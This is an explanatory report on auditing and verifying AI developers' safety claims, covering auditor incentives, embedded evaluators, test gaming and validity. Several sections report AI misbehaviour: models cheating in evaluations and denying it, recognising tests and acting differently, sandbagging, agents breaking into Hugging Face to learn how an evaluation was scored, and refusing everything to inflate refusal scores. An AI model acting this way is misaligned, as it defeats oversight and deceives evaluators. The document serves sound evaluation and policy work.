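Only careful work earns money when some batches are flawed. Once developers become honest and the flaws disappear, careful auditors agree on "flawed" only by accident, and lazy auditors earn more. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine peer prediction with planted errors, which keep flaws common enough for careful work to earn more than laziness.

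The auditors can defeat the scheme by colluding. If both agree to say "sound" every time, each gets $2,500 without reading anything, slightly more than the $2,375 honest auditors keep after their costs. If they agree to say "flawed" every time, each gets $40,000. Planted errors also help against collusion, provided the regulator knows where they are. Two careful auditors would both miss a planted flaw only 1% of the time, so a pair that missed several would be hard to excuse. Batches the regulator knows to be sound would expose a pair that always said "flawed".

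Zhao and colleagues design payments that tolerate some dishonest checkers, but their basic guarantee is that each checker does best by being honest when the others are honest. A regulator can make collusion harder by pairing auditors at random and hiding their identities. This is much easier with thousands of anonymous computers than with the few organisations able to test a leading AI model.

### Auditors inside AI companies

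AI developers now let some outside auditors work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that outside testers used to see mostly the finished model, shortly before its release. They could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the break-in by OpenAI's systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this argument because it provides such work, but the point about timing does not depend on that interest.

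How much an audit can establish depends heavily on access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this:

- AAL-1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and relies heavily on information from the company. It matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
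- AAL-2 adds more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 would require auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would involve continuous checking that could rule out any significant deception by the company.

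These levels describe only how far an auditor has to trust the developer. The public also has to trust the auditor, which could slant its report to keep a client even if it had perfect access. Brundage and colleagues treat this problem separately. They call for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

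Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, goes beyond ordinary outside testing. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions.

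Those redactions have already been extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

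Payment is less of a problem in METR's assessment of Anthropic than it was in Gujarat. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, which is funded by donations, took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But an auditor can depend on a company for things other than money. Before the October announcement, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was not truly independent, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR had already disclosed the social ties. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline the work, though the ties do not show that METR's findings are biased.

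### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a different task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control.

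Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for its six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

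*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo Research. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR that the company had fallen well short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce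 also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is the hardest of the four to regard as an auditor. Its findings mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This kind of work may well make the models safer, but a regulator could not treat it as an independent check on a claim that earns a reward.

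### Licensed private verifiers

Embedded assessments are voluntary, and several lawmakers have proposed a more formal system in which the government would license private "independent verification organisations" to audit developers against safety goals the government sets. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main proposals. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed organisations, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general.

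SB 813 failed in this year's session, though similar proposals may return, and the FRONTIER Act was still a proposal on 4 December 2026. Connecticut, however, has a new AI law that sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

Supporters argue that private organisations understand AI better than legislators and agencies do, and can update their methods faster than governments can rewrite rules. Competition should also push them to develop better tests. But, as AI Frontiers argues, developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Auditors would then compete for the developers' favour. In Gujarat, competition among auditors drove the price of an audit below the cost of the measurements it was supposed to include.

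Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with a few large auditors, each with a reputation to protect, can give stronger incentives for honesty, but they add that recent American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight. They cite research on credit-rating agencies, which found that agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by that company had more business at stake.

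AI Frontiers instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance. The insurer could choose the auditor, and it would want an accurate audit because it would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk. Boomhower's study of Texas oil companies, described earlier, gives this idea some support. However, an insurer can lose no more than its capital, so it has little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would barely bankrupt it and one ten times worse. This is a serious limitation for claims about weapons.

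The table compares these arrangements with the four changes in Gujarat.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who repeats the auditor's work | Pay for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new rules | Random draw | Central fund | Colleges, for 20% of readings | Yes, in year two |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors | Nobody announced | None announced |
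| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Not OpenAI, except for computing and workspace | Nobody announced | None announced |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | Government oversees the verifier | None announced |

METR and Transluce come close to Gujarat's reformed payment system because neither takes a fee from the company it assesses. But wanting continued access to a company can influence an assessor as a fee would. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a broader assessment, whose details are not final, and a harsh report could make OpenAI less willing to allow it. The licensed verifiers would be closer to Gujarat's old system, with government oversight as the main safeguard. Oversight did not stop dishonest auditors in Gujarat, even though the regulator could strike them off.

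The arguments that private auditors bring expertise and speed do not depend on developers choosing them. A regulator could license several organisations, collect a fee from every developer and draw an auditor at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest. Auditors would compete for accuracy bonuses and for places on the list of licensed organisations. Yearly rotation would be wasteful, since a new team may need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of start-up time.

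Back-checks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, the colleges could return to the same chimney or drain with standard equipment. Much of the evidence from an embedded assessment exists only inside the company, and outsiders who read a redacted report cannot repeat the measurements. A second team would need the same access as the first, at least for a random sample of the findings. The developer can refuse this access as long as it is voluntary.

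## Detecting and discouraging gaming of the test

A score can mislead even when the auditor is honest and the test is accurate, if the developer has worked on raising the score instead of improving safety. Gaming means raising the score, or choosing which scores the regulator sees, without raising the true level of safety. It takes four main forms.

| Form of gaming | How it works | Trace it leaves |
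|---|---|---|
| Training to the test | The developer trains the system on the test's requests or close copies | High scores on old requests, lower scores on new ones |
| Reporting the best of several runs | The developer repeats the test and shows only the luckiest result | Scores that fall on a retest |
| Behaving differently when tested | The system recognises the test and acts more safely during it | A gap between test results and real use |
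| Interfering with the measurement | The developer or the system alters what the scorer receives or records | Good results without the work that should have produced them |

An AI system may do either of the last two without instruction from its developer. Gaming can also mean lowering a score. If a developer earns a reward for showing that its system is too weak to help build a weapon, a system that underperforms on purpose will look safer than it is.

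### Training to the test

Developers train to a test because it usually takes less effort than making a system safer in general. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied the same problem in jobs that an employer can only partly measure. For example, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores may lead them to neglect the pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. If two tasks compete for the same effort, a larger bonus for the measured task reduces effort on the other. In the extreme case, where the employer needs both tasks done and the worker does not mind how the effort is divided, the best bonus is zero, provided the worker will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage.

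Rewarding performance on one task harms performance on another only if the two compete. If training a system to refuse dangerous requests in English also made it refuse them in other languages, a reward for the English score would improve both. But a developer can also raise the system's refusal rate by making it refuse almost everything, including harmless questions about chemistry. A regulator that rewards refusals should therefore also measure how often the system refuses harmless requests.

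*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can gain from training on data that resemble a test. The data came from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an automated judge, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much with Arena's human voters. It still shows that a model's score can rise sharply on one kind of test without a similar rise on others.

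To detect this, a regulator can compare a system's scores on old and new requests. Suppose training has raised the system's score on the old ones by two percentage points. With 400 requests of each kind and scores near 95%, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the regulator could easily miss it. With 4,000 of each, the standard error is 0.5 points and the gap would be easy to detect. But the new requests may be harder, so the regulator should also give both sets to systems whose developers never saw the old requests. If those systems score one point lower on the new requests and this one scores three points lower, the two extra points probably come from training to the test.

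When the regulator cannot prevent gaming, it can make the reward depend less on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that it should go further in this direction than the statistics seem to recommend. Suppose that true levels vary between developers with a variance of 1, and that skill at gaming varies independently by the same amount. The regulator sets each reward at b times the score, with both measured from their averages, and wants it to match the true level. Developers game more when the score matters more, so the score equals the true level plus b times the developer's skill at gaming. The average squared error of the reward is then

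(1 − b)² + b⁴,

which is smallest when b is 0.59. But at that weight there is so little gaming that a statistician who analysed the scores would recommend a weight of 0.74. If the regulator took this advice, developers would game more and the scores would become less reliable. After repeated adjustments, the weight would settle at 0.68, with an error of 0.32 instead of 0.29.

The regulator must therefore commit to giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify. The result also assumes that developers differ in how well they can game the test. If gaming raised every score by the same number of points, the regulator could simply subtract those points.

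### Reporting the best of several runs

In the earlier drug example, a company with an ineffective drug could pay $10 million for a 0.5% chance of an approval worth $1 billion, and would lose $5 million on average. Now suppose the $10 million buys three independent attempts and the company shows the regulator only the best one. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.995³ ≈ 1.5%.

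The expected revenue rises to about $15 million, and the same ineffective drug now brings an expected gain of about $5 million. With two attempts, the company would still expect to lose about $25,000. With three, the break-even rule fails because the company no longer pays the full cost of each attempt.

Repeating an AI test is usually much cheaper than repeating a drug trial. With a pass mark of 388 refusals out of 400, a system exactly at the 95% standard passes 3.6% of the time. If each test uses fresh requests, the system's chance of passing at least once rises to 10% with three tests and 31% with ten. If the developer reruns the same 400 requests, the scores vary less, so the developer can benefit less from luck, but a fixed set is the easiest to train on.

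Retests can reveal when developers report only their best runs. If each developer reports the best of ten 400-request runs, scores should fall by about 1.7 points on average in a fresh test. One retest is weak evidence, but an average drop of that size across nine developers would be more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

Singh and colleagues found this kind of selection on Arena, where some companies could test several versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, or 43 including those on Arena's separate vision ranking. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on Arena, but one of their experiments does not depend on their view of the rules. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and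 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but noise alone can raise a developer's reported score if the developer can discard the lower result. The published margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level on average.

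How much companies gained is less clear. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena points out that these numbers depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. But new votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. If the versions really differ, the developer also gains by finding the one Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because a good test should help developers find their best model, but for a safety claim it is a benefit only if the version that does best on the test is also the safest in use.

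Arena has since changed its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of any model tested anonymously before release now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena had first planned to apply this rule only when more than ten versions were tested in parallel. Developers may still test many versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing the discarded scores, but the rules do not require Arena to do so. Arena has also become a business that sells evaluations to AI developers and other customers, which gives it some of the same conflicts of interest as an auditor paid by its clients. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by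 June 2026.

### Behaving differently when tested

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests in about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University had found it by driving the cars with portable onboard measuring equipment. One model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times.

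A predictable schedule can have a similar effect without any special software. Many American air-quality monitors took readings only one day in six, on dates known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare these days with the rest and found that particle pollution was about 1.6% lower when the monitors were running. The gap was concentrated in periods when a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped create the gap.

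Unpredictable audits would have prevented this kind of timing, but they do not help against a firm that can hide a problem whenever the auditor arrives. Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024), in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, look for the best audits in that case. In their model, a problem arises at a random time and only the firm notices. The firm can report it and pay part of the cost of repair, repair it without telling anyone, or spend money on hiding it. The best policy makes prompt reporting the cheapest option, so the regulator can never charge more for reporting than hiding would cost. A higher charge would only encourage firms to hide their problems.

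Suppose the largest possible fine is $10 million and a firm can hide a problem perfectly for $5 million. Repairs cost more than $5 million, an audit costs $2 million, problems arise once every five years on average, and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year. By the paper's formulas, a firm that reports a problem just after an audit pays $4.3 million. The charge for reporting then rises with interest and reaches $5 million after about 19 months. During this time the firm gains nothing by waiting, so the regulator does not need to audit.

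After that, the charge stays at $5 million. Delaying a report for a year would save a firm about $0.5 million in interest, so the regulator begins random audits, with about a 10% chance of one each year. An audit that found the problem would cost the firm $5 million more than reporting it, so the expected cost of being caught cancels the gain from waiting. If the audit finds nothing, the charge returns to $4.3 million and the cycle starts again.

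Wang and colleagues find that fixed audit dates are best only if hiding a problem is expensive and imperfect, and the firm cannot afford to repair it on its own. They assume that the regulator follows its announced policy and that an audit always exposes a problem the firm has not tried to hide. They also assume that audits never produce false alarms, so a regulator with a noisy test would have to use the $10 million fine more cautiously.

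AI systems can learn to tell tests from real use even if no engineer intends it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for it at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants in an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the models often remarked that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

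Opus spontaneously remarked on being tested less often than Sonnet, but it was slightly better at distinguishing the sabotage tests from real use when the researchers asked the models directly. A regulator that counts only spontaneous remarks could therefore wrongly conclude that a model that comments less also notices fewer tests.

Souly and colleagues also built a more realistic test environment, modelled on a real coding tool. On ordinary coding tasks, most models could not tell its records from those of real work, and the best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. Some of this may be unavoidable, because a dangerous request is suspicious wherever it appears. It matters less if the same request would look equally suspicious in real use, since the system would then probably behave the same way.

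Recognising a test can also lead a model to look for the test's answers. pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* summarises an Anthropic study of a test that requires difficult web searches. In 11 of 1,266 problems, the model's answer came from published material about the test. In most of these, the model came across the material by chance, but in two it first worked out that it was probably in an evaluation.

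There is less evidence of deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), which summarises AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models can sometimes underperform strategically when told to. As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. This is still a problem for regulators, because a dishonest developer could tell a model to underperform. One possible check is to train the system briefly on a few correct answers and test it again. If its score jumps, it may have had the ability all along, but this is not proof, because a system that wasn't sandbagging can also learn from the examples.

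### Interfering with the measurement

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study an applicant that can secretly falsify what a test measures, at a cost. They find that the test that leads to the fewest wrong decisions has a pass mark stricter than the real standard, but also approves some applicants below the standard at random.

Suppose approval is worth $10 million and faking each percentage point of refusal rate costs $5 million. Nobody would fake more than two points, so the regulator can protect a 95% standard with a pass mark just above 97%. Systems between 95% and the pass mark meet the standard but must exaggerate to pass. But if faking costs only $1 million a point, the regulator would need a pass mark of 105%, which is impossible. Even with a pass mark of 100%, a system just below 95% could pass by spending about $5 million on faking. To deter it,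 the regulator would have to give it a 50% chance of approval without any faking. A system at 93% would need a 30% chance, and one at 90% would need none.

A regulator would hardly accept those odds for systems that could help someone make a weapon. It is better to make falsification more costly or easier to detect, which Perez-Richet and Skreta show also improves the best test. Their analysis assumes that the applicant knows its true level and that the regulator knows the cost of faking and commits to the test in advance.

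With AI, the system being tested may itself interfere with the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how models behaved in the institute's cybersecurity tests and defined cheating as using a shortcut that the task does not allow, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Every model checked attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases.

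When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI also reads the records of its published tests by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the results, but this slows the work.

Cheating can make a result almost useless even when the evaluator detects it. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A regulator using such a test should decide how to treat cheating before it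 sees the results, or the developer will argue for whichever treatment suits its claim.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a developer that earns more when evaluators find less cheating has a reason to train the system until the monitor finds nothing, whether or not the cheating has stopped.

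The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows how far AI systems may go to learn about a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, found that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal its answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible by mistake. The most extreme case AISI describes also began with such a task. A simple precaution is to confirm that every task has a legitimate solution before giving it to a system.

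### Countermeasures and their costs

A regulator can counter selective reporting by registering every official attempt before it begins and counting all the results. Medical research offers some evidence that registration matters. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large American heart and lung trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials and state their main outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine over the same period may explain part of the fall.

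A regulator that allows several attempts can judge systems more accurately by pooling the results than by counting only the best one. Suppose it allows three attempts of 400 fresh requests each and wants a system that refuses exactly 95% of requests to have less than a 5% chance of approval overall. If the best attempt counts, the pass mark must rise to 390 refusals, and a developer whose system refuses 97% passes about 72% of the time. If the regulator pools the attempts, it can require 1,153 refusals out of 1,200, and the same developer passes about 97% of the time. Pooling uses all the evidence, so a single lucky run is not enough to pass.

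Registration need not cover developers' private tests, which help them find real faults and which the regulator could hardly monitor. A lucky private result does no harm if only a new official test counts. If developers had to publish every early result, as Singh and colleagues propose for those who test models on Arena, some might test less. Singh and colleagues also propose limiting developers to perhaps three versions at a time, which would restrict the selection of lucky results but also legitimate comparisons.

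Secret requests protect against training to the test only until they are used. A developer whose model runs on its own servers receives every request the auditor sends. Singh and colleagues note that companies can collect all the questions their models receive on Arena this way. The regulator must either run the model somewhere the developer cannot watch, which requires the developer to hand over a copy, or write new requests for every test. If an expert charges $50 to write and check one request, a 400-request test costs $20,000 each time, and the 92,000-request test for very rare failures costs $4.6 million. Replacing only some of the requests is cheaper and makes results easier to compare from year to year, but the developer may already have seen the reused ones.

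Unannounced tests work best when they are run through ordinary accounts on the version that customers use. The developer then cannot prepare a special version, and the system has fewer clues that it is being tested. The regulator would need a legal right to do this, and perhaps an agreement with a few of the developer's staff so that security teams do not mistake the test for an attack. Souly and colleagues' work suggests that realism will help most with ordinary tasks and least with the extreme requests that regulators worry about most.

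Regulators can avoid the artificial setting by checking models in real use, as testers did with portable equipment on Volkswagen's cars, but dangerous requests are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, the regulator must screen 4 million conversations to find 400. A screening tool that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would add about 4,000 false leads, and someone would have to read them all. This is expensive and intrudes on the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong. The developer also usually holds the records, so the regulator needs a way to confirm that they are complete.

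A large gap between results on the official test and in real use means something is wrong, but the developer did not necessarily cheat. Real attackers may be more skilled than the people who wrote the test, and users may have found weaknesses nobody knew about. The regulator can narrow down the cause by including some of the real requests in its next official test. If the system refuses them on the test but complied with them in real use, it is probably responding to the test conditions. If it complies with them in both, the original test was probably too easy.

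## Finding and correcting a miscalibrated evaluation

A test can give wrong results even when nobody is gaming it. The automated judge may misclassify a certain kind of refusal, or the test requests may look nothing like those that attackers send. The rules described earlier for pass marks, audits and fines assume that the test's error rates are known, so a regulator with the wrong rates can follow them correctly and still reward the wrong developers.

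In the earlier drug example, with a $10 million trial and an approval worth $1 billion, a false-pass rate of 0.5% deterred companies with ineffective drugs from applying. If the regulator thinks the rate is 0.5% but it is actually 3%, a company with an ineffective drug can expect $30 million in revenue and a gain of $20 million, so it will apply.

Fines can fail in the same way. With a quarter of claims audited, the earlier fine of $50 million was just large enough to deter a lie worth $10 million, provided the test failed 90% of liars and 10% of honest claimants. If the real rates are 60% and 40%, lying adds only $2.5 million to the expected fine (0.25 × 0.2 × $50 million), so the lie is profitable. Honest claimants' expected loss from false alarms also rises, from $1.25 million to $5 million.

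A longer test reduces noise but not systematic error, and the regulator cannot tell from 400 graded answers alone that the judge is too lenient. To find such an error, the regulator has to compare the test with evidence from outside it.

### Testing the test

The most direct check is to run the test on systems that the regulator already knows to be unsafe and count how many pass. If none of 300 such systems passed, the rule of three would put the false-pass rate below 1%. Confirming the 0.5% rate in the drug example would take about 600 systems with no passes.

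Collections of AI systems known to be bad are small. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and each trained not to confess. A test that caught all 56 would show only that its false-pass rate is below about 5%. If models with the same behaviour tend to pass or fail together, the evidence is closer to 14 independent trials, and the limit rises to 19%. The behaviours were also easier to find in models that had learned them from artificial documents than in models that had learned them from demonstrations. A false-pass rate measured on implanted faults may therefore not hold for faults that arise by accident.

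Checking the judge alone, by giving it answers with known errors, takes less work. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) did this for an automated grader of AI code reviews. The grader had a perfect record on easy errors, which did not prove much, so the researchers changed 12 true statements about code just enough to make each one false. The grader caught all 12, but this is still compatible with a miss rate of about 25%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a similar result well. Its evaluation raised no false signals in 20 cases where there was nothing to find. The researchers gave the false-signal rate as at most 13.9% and compared it with a limit of 20% chosen in advance.

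The regulator should also test systems without faults, because a test that fails every system would catch all the faulty ones. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing AI-controlled robots in simulation, includes such a check. Of 1,600 runs with an injected fault, 699 broke at least one safety requirement. The 1,600 runs without a fault produced no false alarms. If those runs were independent, the false-alarm rate is below 0.2%.

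Next, a second laboratory should repeat the test. If each laboratory puts 4,000 requests to a system that refuses about 95% of them, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points. A gap of two points therefore means the laboratories are measuring different things, but it doesn't show which one is right. Agreement doesn't prove the scores are right either, because two laboratories that use the same requests and the same judge will make the same mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using an identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. The second laboratory should therefore write its own requests and use a different judge.

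After approval, the regulator can compare scores with incidents. Suppose it divides the approved systems into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half with equal use, and the scores imply that the lower half should cause two-thirds of all incidents. With only ten incidents, the lower half would cause five or fewer about one time in five, even if the test worked perfectly. With 100 incidents, it would cause 50 or fewer less than once in 1,000 times. The regulator sees incidents only from systems it approved, so this comparison can reveal false passes but not false alarms.

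Finally, the regulator must watch for drift, a change in the test's error rates over time. For instance, the company that runs a judge model may update it without notice. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that AI graders on shared online services failed a reliability test designed in advance. To detect drift, the regulator could keep 1,000 harmful answers with agreed labels and have the judge grade them every month. A rise in the judge's miss rate from 10% to 15% would be more than three standard errors.

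### Whether the test measures the claim

A test could pass all these checks and still lack validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a test made up of single-sentence requests might catch every system that fails on such requests, produce the same score at two laboratories and remain stable for years, yet provide no information about long, deceptive conversations.

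Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers first separates properties that a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract ones that a tester can only infer, such as intelligence. The claim that a model "refuses 95% of dangerous requests" concerns a directly measurable property once the regulator has defined the claim's terms, while the claim that it is "safe" concerns an abstract one and needs much more evidence. The guide then distinguishes five kinds of validity, which the table applies to the refusal test.

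| Kind of validity | Question | How the refusal test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all relevant cases? | It contains no long conversations |
| Criterion | Do its results agree with a trusted standard? | Systems with high scores do no better against expert attackers |
| Construct | Does it measure the intended property? | A system scores well by refusing anything that contains the word "explosive" |
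| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | A system refuses in English but complies in other languages |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | The judge misreads refusals in some languages, so developers serving those users fail |

The main example in Stanford HAI's guide is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score largely supports the claim that a system can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but it is weaker evidence of ability in specialised science generally and hardly any evidence of general reasoning. The guide describes these ratings as subjective, but the example shows that the strength of a score as evidence depends on the claim. The guide warns that invalid tests could create false confidence in unsafe systems or lead to needless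 restrictions on safe ones. It recommends that developers in critical fields such as healthcare state, before deployment, which claims their tests support and why.

At present, outsiders often cannot make this judgement. *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 audit by Chaudhury, examined 61 claims from 16 public disclosures by 12 AI developers. It used a six-field rubric to assess whether someone could reproduce each claim from the information released with it. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat it.

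The rubric measures only whether outsiders can check a claim, so the other 79% could still be true. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and he designed the rubric himself, so another auditor might set a different standard for what counts as checkable. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the overall share of checkable claims could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

A larger audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, found a similar pattern. Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public project that evaluates language models. Only 26.3% of the safety claims were well supported, compared with 38.1% of all claims. The two audits used different scales, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A regulator that offers a reward could remove most of the obstacles Chaudhury found by accepting only claims with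 precise wording, a full description of the test and access for its auditor.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

A carefully reviewed evaluation can still be bad. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a system solves one if its code passes a set of hidden tests. Before OpenAI released the collection in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each problem. Leading AI developers then used it as a standard measure of coding ability.

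OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details, such as a function name the problem never mentioned, and so rejected correct code. In another 18.8%, they checked for features the description left out.

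The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole set, and the problems outside the audit may have flaws too. A system that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

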